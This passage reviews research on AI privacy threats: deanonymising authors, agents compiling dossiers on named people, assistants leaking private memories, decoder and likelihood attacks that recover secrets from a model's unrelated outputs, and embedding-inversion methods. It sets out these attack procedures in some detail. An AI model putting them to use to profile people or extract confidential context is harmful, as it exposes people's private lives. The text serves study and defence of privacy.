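The group at risk is growing, though. Letting Fable 5.2 reason for longer raised its accuracy from 8% to 44% on 19 Reddit accounts it had learned little about. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from existing models' weights. Rewriting a text with AI to disguise its style protects some people more than others. It cut Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%, but on stories by the authors it had learned most about, the model still identified about 27 of 34, down from 32.

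The models rarely refused to guess. When accessed through Anthropic's API, Fable 5.2 refused on 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments. It refused on 323 when accessed through Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so Anthropic could evidently make refusals more common.

### Compiling a dossier on a named person

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that researches a named person online and writes a dossier. Chen and colleagues' agent did the same job for less than $3 a person, but far less thoroughly. The average dossier from the newer agent contains 12,800 words and 12 photographs and costs about $100, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), an article about the study on the Russian site SecurityLab.

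About 140 people volunteered as subjects, and 89 of them read their dossiers in full and answered a survey. On average, they rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same dossier. About 80% saw at least one fact that they had thought was extremely hard to find. One dossier listed the dates of two overlapping relationships and exposed an affair that the volunteer "thought was well hidden". Another volunteer was surprised to see a link to their father, because neither of them had ever written about it publicly. Twenty-seven percent of the volunteers saw a potential for serious harm.

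Paleka and colleagues also hired three professional investigators. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on matters such as family, relationships and home.

| | Questions answered correctly | Average cost per investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, small budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

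The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could answer. Seven subjects is a small sample, and as Antipov notes, the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources. The comparison therefore covers online research, not detective work in general. But the costs differed about eighteenfold, and much of that gap would probably remain in a fairer test.

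The dossiers also contained mistakes, and 97% of volunteers found at least one in theirs. In a closer check of the material on 20 volunteers, about 3% of statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. Even this low error rate can affect most dossiers because they are long. If 3% of statements are false and the errors are independent, a dossier with 100 statements has a 95% chance of containing at least one false statement.

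Some errors were comic, such as mistaking a pet cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister, but others could be damaging. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the study, one dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and 13% of the false statements assessed could have done serious harm. A reader who has checked a dozen other claims and found them correct has little reason to doubt the false one.

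Planting false information did not work well as a defence for the one volunteer who tried it. The volunteer left decoys online, including thanks to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent noted the deception in its dossier, and the invented girlfriend made it use only 5% more of its budget. In the survey, 42% of volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help. Chen and colleagues found that most of the commercial models they tested never refused when web search was turned on.

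### Does combining public facts wrong anyone?

The case that compiling a dossier from public facts wrongs nobody has three premises:

1. Every fact in the dossier was already public.
2. Reading a public fact, or writing it down, wrongs nobody.
3. If none of the steps wrongs a person, taking all of them together doesn't either.

If all three are true, the conclusion holds however intimate the dossier is.

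The claim that every fact was already public is doubtful for the dossiers Paleka and colleagues produced. The agent had to infer the affair, which nobody had published. Relatives and friends had posted some of the material without asking the subject. The agent could also use commercial services that search leaked data, which was never meant to be public. A defender of the argument could exclude leaked data and reply that drawing conclusions from what one has read is only thinking. That version is harder to dismiss, but it covers far fewer dossiers.

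*Practical obscurity* is the privacy that people have when information about them is technically available but takes too much work to find. Paleka and colleagues note that US law recognises the idea, and that the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in 2014. The court ordered Google to delist a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, on the grounds that a search engine can interfere with privacy by aggregating data, even if every source is public.

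The cost of investigating people used to limit who got investigated. Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, argued that the need for human labour had always limited spying. Lermen and colleagues concede that models use the same clues a good investigator would, only more cheaply. Investigating 1,000 job applicants would cost an employer $284,000 at $284 a person but $16,000 at $16, and some employers would pay the lower amount. An obvious objection is that nobody has a right to other people's inefficiency, since obscurity was a side effect of paper archives and slow searches, and skilled investigators could always get past it. But people decided what to post when such scrutiny was expensive, and they can't take back what others have already copied.

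The *mosaic theory* challenges the third premise, that harmless steps add up to a harmless whole, because a combination of facts can reveal information that no single fact does. Under this theory, US courts have treated the long-term collection of individually observable facts, such as a person's movements, as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government. One sighting of a man outside a clinic reveals little, but a year of sightings on public streets may reveal his illness, his religion and whom he is sleeping with.

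The mosaic theory has well-known weaknesses. It is hard to say how many sightings must be combined before it applies, and the Fourth Amendment does not restrain a jealous ex-partner or a landlord. Taken too far, the theory would also imply that biographers, and parents who check up on a childminder, do wrong. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute a premise about every possible combination, and a year of tracking is a good one. The general argument therefore fails, but this does not show that every dossier wrongs its subject. Under contextual integrity, whether a dossier does so depends on who receives it and for what purpose.

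Victims usually have to know what happened before they can complain, which weakens the narrower argument that the law should punish stalking, blackmail or unfair rejection and leave research alone. A job applicant turned down because of a dossier may never learn that it exists, or that the sentence that counted against them was one of the 3% that were false.

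## Assistants whose ordinary replies reveal private context

Someone who posts nothing online may still give an AI assistant their calendar, inbox and medical letters, because the assistant can't do much for them otherwise. Many assistants also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the context of later ones. When such an assistant writes to an employer, a landlord or a hotel, its message can reveal private facts even if nobody is attacking the assistant.

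Suppose an assistant's user has diabetes, and a colleague booking hotel rooms for a work trip asks what the user needs. The assistant could reply that the user is diabetic, which is direct leakage, or ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, which is inferential leakage. It could also send a reply whose meaning is unrelated to diabetes but whose wording, length or layout differs slightly from what it would have sent for a user without diabetes. This is statistical leakage. The colleague wouldn't notice the difference, but an adversary who had studied thousands of the model's replies might.

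### Stating the secret

Most tests of assistants look for direct leakage. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim et al., 2023) introduced ConfAIde, a four-tier benchmark. In the first two tiers, a model rates how sensitive a type of information is and how well a particular use of it would meet people's expectations. In the third, one character confides in another, who later has a reason to tell someone else, and the model writes what the confidant says. In the fourth and hardest, the model summarises a meeting that began with a secret about someone who joined later. GPT-4 revealed the secret 22% of the time in the stories and 39% of the time in the meetings, even though it was instructed to protect privacy.

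*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared how models answer questions about privacy with how they behave as agents. In each of 493 cases, an agent has read something private, such as a calendar entry about lunch with a recruiter, and must take the last step of a task, such as emailing the user's manager. GPT-4 did well when asked whether sharing the information would be acceptable, but as an agent it leaked private information in 26% of cases, even with a prompt telling it to preserve privacy.

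*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models the memories of ten invented people, about 147 facts each, and asked for messages to recipients such as doctors and loan officers. A fact may be necessary for one recipient and inappropriate for another. The main score is the share of facts that a model ever reveals to a wrong recipient, so it grows with use. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran every prompt five times. More cautious prompts reduced these violations, but GPT-5 then left out necessary facts too. *CI-Work*, a benchmark for workplace agents, found violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9% and the same trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

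The benchmarks differ in what they count as a leak. The judge in CIMemories counts a fact as leaked only if the message explicitly states its whole value, so a request for somewhere to keep insulin would not count. PrivacyLens uses a classifier that judges whether the recipient could infer the fact. For its stories, ConfAIde gives a second model only the reply and asks it whom the secret concerns. PrivacyLens and ConfAIde can therefore catch some inferential leakage, but they don't report it separately.

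An assistant can also state a fact that nobody told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a later session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Asked for a packing list, the assistant might combine these details and write that the user is attending counselling there on that date. Across 288 synthetic cases and six memory systems, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, stated the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. With complete transcripts instead of retrieved memories, it did so in 22.9%. A filter that checks each note as the system stores it would miss the problem, because each note is harmless on its own.

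### Letting the recipient work it out

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the recipient of a routine message could infer something sensitive about the user. They gave each of ten invented people 27 ordinary memories, then added three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. One record describes a tax deduction for insulin and glucose monitors. The assistant then answered one of ten requests about things like hotels, flights and company dinners.

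Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played a curious but not hostile recipient. It read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes. The researchers excluded the few combinations in which the task required the assistant to act on something in the sensitive records.

A recipient might also guess diabetes by luck, or because of something in the ordinary memories. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated every request with the three sensitive records removed and subtracted the result. With five replies in each condition,

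leakage = average of [max_i I(y_i, a) − max_i I(y_i⁰, a)]

where y_i is a reply written with the sensitive records, y_i⁰ is one written without them, and I is 1 if any guess names the attribute a and 0 otherwise. If recipients guessed the attribute in 30% of cases with the records and 5% without, leakage would be 25%.

The privacy-aware prompt in the table told the assistant not to overshare and to include only the personal details that the recipient needed.

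| Model | Direct, ordinary prompt | Inferential, ordinary prompt | Direct, privacy-aware prompt | Inferential, privacy-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

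With the privacy-aware prompt, three models almost never named the attribute, but the recipient could still infer it in 16% to 25% of cases. The prompt had little effect on usefulness here, since every model met all the task's requirements at least 90% of the time.

The size of the gap depends partly on how Huang and colleagues measured it. They detected direct leakage with a list of words, so a reply saying that the user keeps kosher and observes Shabbat counts as direct only if it also contains "Jewish", "Judaism" or "Jew". Most people would call that reply a paraphrase. A case also counts as a leak if any of the five replies reveals the attribute, whereas a real user sends only one. Finally, the leakage rate doesn't include the recipient's wrong guesses, although a colleague who assumed that everyone wanting a refrigerator had diabetes would often be mistaken.

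Most of the clues are ones an attentive colleague would notice, such as low-sodium meals, a seat near the toilets, or non-alcoholic drinks with fully cooked food. They tend to come from help that the assistant offers without being asked. More reasoning did not stop GPT-6.1 Sol from giving such clues. With the privacy-aware prompt, the recipient's top guess was right in 21% to 25% of cases at every level of reasoning effort. Deleting the name of the condition from the memories only lowered the rate from 21.0% to 20.6%, because the model could still infer what the user might need from the remaining details.

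Huang and colleagues don't conclude that assistants should stop being considerate. An assistant can ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication, or check with the user before sending a revealing request. Huang and colleagues count every correct inference as a privacy violation, which is stricter than contextual integrity requires. Some people with diabetes would be happy for a hotel to know about their condition, though perhaps not a colleague.

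### Leaving a trace in unrelated text

The probability of each token depends on everything in the context, including facts that the reply never uses. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether an adversary can exploit this with only black-box access. They describe the attack as a *predicate inference game*, where a predicate is a yes-or-no fact about the context, such as whether it contains a memory of a pregnancy:

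1. A challenger picks a context c without showing it to the adversary.
2. The adversary sends k permitted prompts and reads the replies.
3. The adversary guesses whether the predicate is true of c, and wins if the guess is right.

The adversary prepares by writing their own contexts, so that they know the right answer for each, and collecting the same model's replies. From these they estimate P(r | p, b), the probability of reply r to prompt p when the answer is b. During the game, they choose the answer that makes the observed replies most probable:

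b̂ = argmax_b P(r_1 | p_1, b) × … × P(r_k | p_k, b)

This is the same Bayesian reasoning that an attacker applies to forum posts, except that it uses no prior and the clues are whole replies. Nobody can tabulate every possible reply, so the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, the decoder, to do the estimating. The decoder is passive, meaning it only reads what the assistant would have written anyway.

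In the main experiments, eight commercial models received a secret number and an instruction never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then made harmless requests, many of them for lists of random numbers, and trained decoders to recover the secret digit by digit. They recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini. For eight-digit secrets, they got 41% of the individual digits right with Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing detectable when secrets had four or more digits.

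These figures are best cases because the researchers report whichever prompt and decoder worked best for each model and length. The 82% also depends on an adaptive method that uses the digits recovered so far to choose the next request. Without it, the figure for Opus was 44%. In an active variant, the adversary instead plants instructions that make the assistant encode the secret in its reply.

The passive attack requires an adversary who knows which model the assistant runs on, can query that model freely, and can exchange messages with the assistant that holds the secret. The adversary must also know how many digits the secret has, and the assistant's instructions must single it out as confidential. A basic two-digit decoder cost between $1 and $209 to prepare, depending on the model, and the adaptive four-digit decoder for Opus cost about $5,000. Once trained, though, a decoder can be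 used against anyone whose assistant runs on that model.

### Why protecting a number can expose it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the leak comes from *suppression*, the model's tendency to avoid a value that it has to protect. They define it as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the numbers of that length that the model writes, and P(uniform) is how often it would appear if the model chose evenly. A model that never writes the secret scores 1, and one that writes it at the chance rate scores 0. If a model told to protect 47 keeps producing lists without 47, the gap is a clue. It is a weak one alone, since each two-digit number has a 13% chance of being absent from 200 evenly chosen numbers. The decoder does better because it has learned what the model's lists normally look like.

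In the most convincing test, the researchers added decoy numbers of the same length to the context, and the decoder recovered only the protected number at rates above chance. So the leak isn't just a general effect of the model having seen a number.

The wording of the instruction also mattered, and for some models, insisting more strongly on secrecy made the secret easier to recover. A decoder got 64% of digits right for Opus under a long, formal confidentiality policy, but 5%, which is below chance, under a one-line request to keep the secret private. The decoder's accuracy for GPT-5.4 fell from 62% to 17% with the same change. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under both instructions.

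Comparisons between models are weaker evidence. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, but this mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Opus suppressed its secrets less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

The researchers also followed one open model, OLMo 3 32B Think, through its training. They measured the decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret in bits, where 6.64 means that nothing leaked and 0 means complete recovery. The figure was 2.91 after pretraining. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered it by 0.98, training on preferences made little difference, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it by another 0.52, to 1.37. Later training increased the leak, but most of it was present before the model was trained to follow instructions. This counts somewhat against the idea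 that obedience causes the leak, although a pretrained model may also imitate the secrecy in its prompt.

Realistic contexts often weakened the effect. When the two-digit secret was one line in a memory file with many other numbers, exact recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Opus and from 49% to 1%, the chance rate, for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the exception, at about 60%.

### Scoring candidates with the model itself

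An adversary who has the model's weights doesn't need to train a decoder. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the prompt of the open model Qwen3-8B, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. They then inserted candidate PINs into the same prompt and calculated how probable each would have made the observed lists. For a list y made up of tokens w_1 to w_T, the score of candidate s is

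ℓ(y; s) = (1/T) × Σ_t log P(w_t | c(s), w_1 … w_(t−1))

where c(s) is the prompt with s in it. Dividing by T stops longer lists from counting for more. The adversary adds up the scores over n lists and picks the best candidate:

ŝ = argmax_s [ℓ(y_1; s) + … + ℓ(y_n; s)]

From a single list, Bhardwaj and colleagues could tell which of four PINs the prompt contained, or that it contained none, 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. To find a PIN among all 10,000 possibilities, they used about 20 lists and discarded any that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. The attack still recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and 36 were among its top five candidates. As the model began its list, probes on its hidden states could read the PIN's first digit with 97.8% accuracy, so the model was evidently representing the PIN even though it never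 wrote it.

Stronger instructions helped here. Telling Qwen3-8B to act as if no password existed cut the one-list accuracy from 79% to 50%, and warning the model about an audit for leaks cut it to 44%. This seems to contradict the results for Opus and GPT-5.4, but those models were instructed to guard a number under the long policy, while Bhardwaj and colleagues told theirs to disregard the password or expect an audit. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of instruction on the same model.

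The attack needs the model's weights and something close to the exact prompt, and the researchers tried it only on numeric outputs. It fully recovered one of six PINs with Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six with OLMo-2-7B. Scoring Qwen's lists with either of those models worked much less well than scoring them with Qwen, so an adversary can't simply substitute another open model.

Other methods can transfer between models even if directly comparing likelihoods does not. The decoders that Fairoze and colleagues trained on one commercial model worked partially on some others. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* describes an adversary who sends only harmless queries and uses a weaker model as a surrogate for the target. With black-box access, the attack succeeded up to 80% of the time on vision-language models, which process images as well as text. With grey-box access, meaning partial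 access to the target's internals or outputs beyond plain text, it succeeded up to 100% of the time on both vision-language and text models.

### From digits to ordinary prose

Lists of random numbers suit the attacker unusually well because the model has many equally acceptable choices at every step, the secret is the same kind of content as the output, and the attacker can list every possible secret. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 10 instead, the lists hardly varied and accuracy fell to chance. In the main experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, requests for open-ended or conversational text revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets on any model.

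A single secret digit left traces in ordinary replies. Fairoze and colleagues took 178 prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot and deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. The best decoder for each of the six models tested still recovered between 26% and 79% of the secrets, compared with 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, the length of the reply was the most useful clue. Decoders trained on shuffled answers did no better than chance. But there were only 80 test cases and ten possible secrets, so the result is far from showing that a decoder could recover a password from an email.

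Their test on user memories is closer to what assistants do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages for CIMemories tasks with 15 randomly selected memories about one invented person in its context. For each memory, the decoder predicted from the message whether the context had included it. The decoder had an advantage of 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language-model judge that checked for explicit repetition. From one email about productivity at work, the decoder correctly detected a memory that the user had read two books about adoption, though the email never mentioned adoption.

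The comparison doesn't show how much of this was statistical leakage. The judge missed anything that a message merely implied, so part of the decoder's lead may come from hints that a careful human would also notice. A recipient like the one in InferPriv would have been a better baseline. The decoder also produces many false positives. It caught 63.8% of the memories that were present and wrongly flagged 31.9% of those that were not. If one user in 100 had a particular fact in memory, only about 2% of the people flagged would have it. At a stricter setting with 2.4% false positives, the decoder caught 14% of the memories, compared with 8.2% for the judge, and about 6% of the people flagged would have the fact, assuming the same one-in-100 rate.

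*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested whether secret words leak into the fiction that models write. Told not to reveal "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Told to actively hide "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. Most models' stories drifted towards the secret word when the models were told not to reveal it, and away from it when they were told to hide it. Someone who knows that stories drift away from a hidden word can reverse their guesses and recover most of the signal.

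Any reader could work out the secret from the lighthouse story, and much of private context's effect on prose is probably in the meaning, as it is here. Researchers have also found purely statistical traces, but so far only where the attacker could choose from a short list of possible secrets or knew which memories to look for. Fairoze and colleagues did not test free-text secrets, whose possible values nobody can list. For a user who doesn't want a colleague to learn about their diabetes, an email's mention of a refrigerator for medical supplies is currently a greater risk than the email's length.

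## Recovering text from embeddings

An assistant can't reread a user's whole inbox for every request. Many systems instead cut stored documents into passages and run each one through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into an embedding. They keep the embeddings in a vector database. The encoder also embeds each new request, and the database finds the passages with the most similar embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

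cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Encoders learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, so a search for "kidney treatment" can find a message about dialysis that contains neither word.

Companies often rent the database from a specialist provider. The customer can send only embeddings and keep the text, because the provider only has to return the number of the matching document. Some organisations may keep only embeddings to minimise the personal data they hold. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, warn that these organisations may still be holding recoverable text. Embeddings look private because nobody can read a list of numbers and neural networks are generally hard to run backwards. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, noted the temptation to treat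 an embedding as "simply a vector of real numbers" and therefore safer to share than text.

An embedding is large enough to hold the wording of a short text, though an encoder doesn't necessarily preserve it. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480 bits, while an embedding of 768 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 12,288.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Embedding every possible text until one matches a stolen embedding is impractical because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Song and Raghunathan instead trained a model on texts and their embeddings to predict which words a text contained. They recovered 50% to 70% of the words in short texts, but not their order, so they could not have distinguished "the nurse reported the doctor" from "the doctor reported the nurse". Embeddings also revealed authorship. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences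 per author, attacks using some embeddings were 1.5 to 3 times as good as earlier methods at telling hundreds of authors apart.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole passages in order. If e is the stolen embedding and φ is the encoder, the attacker wants the text

x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e)

Their method, Vec2Text, approaches it in rounds:

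1. A model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings guesses a text from e.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets back its embedding, ê.
3. A second model, the corrector, takes e, ê, the difference e − ê and the guessed text, and writes a new version.
4. The attacker embeds the new version and repeats the correction, for up to 50 rounds.

In the most thorough version, the attacker keeps several candidate texts in each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to e. Comparing embeddings is essential, since a corrector trained without the embeddings of its own guesses recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the full version.

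One of their examples is a Wikipedia sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name, and later rounds fixed the details.

| Round | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
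| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The only thing wrong in round 3 was a missing comma.

Recovery gets harder as texts get longer. The table gives results for the most thorough search on two encoders, the open model GTR-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. Token F1 is twice the number of tokens the original and the reconstruction share, regardless of order, divided by the total number of tokens in both texts.

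| Encoder | Text | Average length | Recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99% |
| ada-002 | Web passages | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96% |
| ada-002 | Web passages | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84% |

On unfamiliar text, such as news and scientific abstracts, token F1 at about 128 tokens ranged from 52% to 65%. The first guess alone scored 34% to 40% on the same texts, so common words probably made up a good part of the overlap.

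### Exact text, meaning and private facts

The exact recovery rate is the easiest result to interpret, but it can badly understate a leak. Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens. The patients' real names had been removed from the notes, and other researchers had inserted fake ones. Vec2Text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. One reconstruction that counted as a failure changed the patient's name from "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" but still included the detail that the infant was on a ventilation tube. Medical details were harder to recover than names. The attack did best on generic words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on specific descriptions such as "hypoxic".

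Overlap scores have a similar problem because they give every word the same weight. Suppose a clinic's database holds an embedding of this invented sentence:

> Maria Keller tested positive for HIV on Tuesday and has not told her employer.

One attack produces "HIV diagnosis this week: Maria Keller is hiding it from work." Another produces "Laura Becker tested positive for flu on Tuesday and has not told her employer." Counting whole words as tokens, the HIV reconstruction shares three words with the original and has an F1 of 2 × 3 / (14 + 11), or 24%. The flu reconstruction shares eleven and scores 79%. BLEU, another common score, is based on matching runs of up to four words. The HIV reconstruction would score zero on standard BLEU because its longest match with the original is two words, "Maria Keller". Yet it reveals the patient's name, her diagnosis and the fact that she is hiding it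 from work, while the flu reconstruction has the wrong person and the wrong disease.

Scores based on meaning would treat the HIV reconstruction more fairly, but they can overstate a leak. A model that reconstructs a question about measles symptoms as one about mumps symptoms recovers most of the meaning but gets the most important fact, the disease, wrong. To measure a privacy leak, researchers have to check whether the names and diagnoses were recovered, as Morris and colleagues did. Many later studies report only overlap or similarity.

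### What the attacker needs

A Vec2Text attacker who has stolen an embedding must also know which encoder produced it, query that encoder in every round, and train on millions of texts paired with their embeddings. Anyone can buy these embeddings if the encoder is commercial, and at 2023 prices, embedding 5 million passages of 70 tokens each cost $35. But a company might use a private encoder or limit the number of queries. Later researchers have looked for ways around each requirement.

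In *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, Huang, Tsai and colleagues describe an attack that does not query the encoder. The attacker uses a leaked set of texts and their embeddings to train a surrogate model that imitates the encoder, then attacks the surrogate. The reconstructions were rough. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, cite a ROUGE-L score of 22 out of 100 for an OpenAI encoder on one dataset, up from 14 with an older method. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

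Huang, Tsai and colleagues used about 8,000 leaked pairs. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, cut this to between one and 1,000, which makes theirs a few-shot attack. The attacker first trains a model to turn embeddings from their own encoder back into text, using 150,000 public sentences. They then embed the few leaked texts with their own encoder too, and find the matrix W that best converts the victim's embeddings into theirs:

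min_W Σ_i |a_i − v_i W|²

where v_i is the victim's embedding of text i and a_i is the attacker's. This is ordinary least-squares regression, which a computer solves in one step. The attacker can then multiply any other stolen embedding by W and decode the result.

With a single pair, the attack's ROUGE-L score was about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. One pair is therefore close to useless, although Chen, Xu and Bjerva describe the attack as partly successful at that point. The score passed 20 with 30 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, it reached 41 for two OpenAI encoders, while Vec2Text stayed below 20 on the same amount of data. Most of the remaining errors probably came from the attacker's own decoder, which scored only 54 on embeddings that needed no conversion.

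Zero-shot attacks need no leaked pairs of text and embedding, and no training beforehand. Raelijohn and colleagues describe a 2025 method in which a general-purpose language model drafts a text and keeps rewriting it, guided by how close each version's embedding is to the target. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also has a language model write candidate sentences. Each query to the victim's encoder produces a new pair, which the attacker uses to update a linear conversion between their own encoder's embeddings and the victim's during the attack. The attacker must still be able to query the victim's encoder.

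Keeping the encoder's name secret may not help much either. Raelijohn and colleagues showed how to identify it from search results alone when the documents are public, as in a tool that searches medical journals. The attacker sends a query to the system, runs the same query through each candidate encoder on their own copy of the documents, and rules out any candidate that retrieves a different set. Strings of random letters and instructions such as "Short answer only" can be useful queries because they have little to do with any document. The method can identify the encoder only if it is among the candidates.

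### Translating between embedding spaces

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a way to translate between the vectors of different encoders. Two encoders usually give the same sentence completely different vectors, so comparing them directly is no better than comparing random numbers. Translation gives an attacker a way to work with a stolen database of embeddings without knowing the encoder, being able to query it, or having any matching texts.

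Jha and colleagues start from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large neural networks converge on the same underlying representation of the world. They propose a stronger version, in which networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, such as text, should have representations that can be translated into one another without matched examples. Someone with two maps of the same country, one rotated and missing its place names, could still line them up from the pattern of towns and empty land. Similarly, texts about insulin should lie near texts about diabetes and far from texts about ferries, whichever encoder produced the vectors.

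Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, takes one set of embeddings from the unknown encoder and another set, made from different texts, from an encoder the attacker can use. It learns to convert both into a shared space and back out again under three main constraints. A second network must be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones, an embedding translated into the other space and back must end up where it started, and embeddings that were close together before translation must stay close together. When Jha and colleagues removed any of these constraints, the method stopped working.

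A translated embedding counted as correct if its nearest neighbour among 8,192 real embeddings came from the same text. For five text encoders and Wikipedia-based data, 82% to 100% of translations were correct, depending on the pair of encoders. This is strong evidence that these encoders share a geometry, at least for ordinary prose. Results varied much more for CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, and for hospital records. Between encoders built on different base models, only 1% to 60% of translations of hospital records were correct.

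A translated embedding is useful to an attacker only if it reveals something about the original text. Jha and colleagues compared translated embeddings of hospital records with embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions. For encoders with different base models, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one in 9% to 36% of cases, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% with the correct encoder. They also ran a zero-shot inversion on translated embeddings of 50 corporate emails. For the best pairs of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed information about 80% of the emails, but this is a lenient test. One email listing trades for a man called John became a remark that future transactions "may await John G". The attack had recovered a first name and a topic, which may be enough for a blackmailer or a competitor but not enough to reconstruct the email.

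The attacker also needs a lot of embeddings. With 50,000 from the unknown encoder, one translator found the right match 81% of the time, but with 10,000 the rate fell to 1%. The method therefore suits someone who has stolen a large database, not someone with a single vector. In these experiments, both sets of embeddings came from the same kind of text. A thief with a hospital's database would have to align embeddings of patient records with embeddings of whatever public text they could find, which may be harder.

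### Newer encoders and longer texts

Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text to attack two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, along with GTR-base. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short question. The table shows how many of these texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
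|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The 9.0% here is for GTR-base, the same encoder from which Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages, so the lower figure doesn't indicate an improvement in safety. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate at a time. They also trained the attack on web passages, while Morris and colleagues trained and tested theirs on Wikipedia. The new figures come from a modest attack, and a more determined attacker would probably recover more.

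The result for health-related prompts is also less alarming than it looks, because these were requests containing words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not patient notes, and many may have followed familiar patterns that are easy to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered the name of a disease. Rewording the general prompts lowered the exact recovery rate for the OpenAI encoder from 24.5% to 19.8%. This suggests that predictable phrasing makes prompts easier to recover, though the difference could have other causes.

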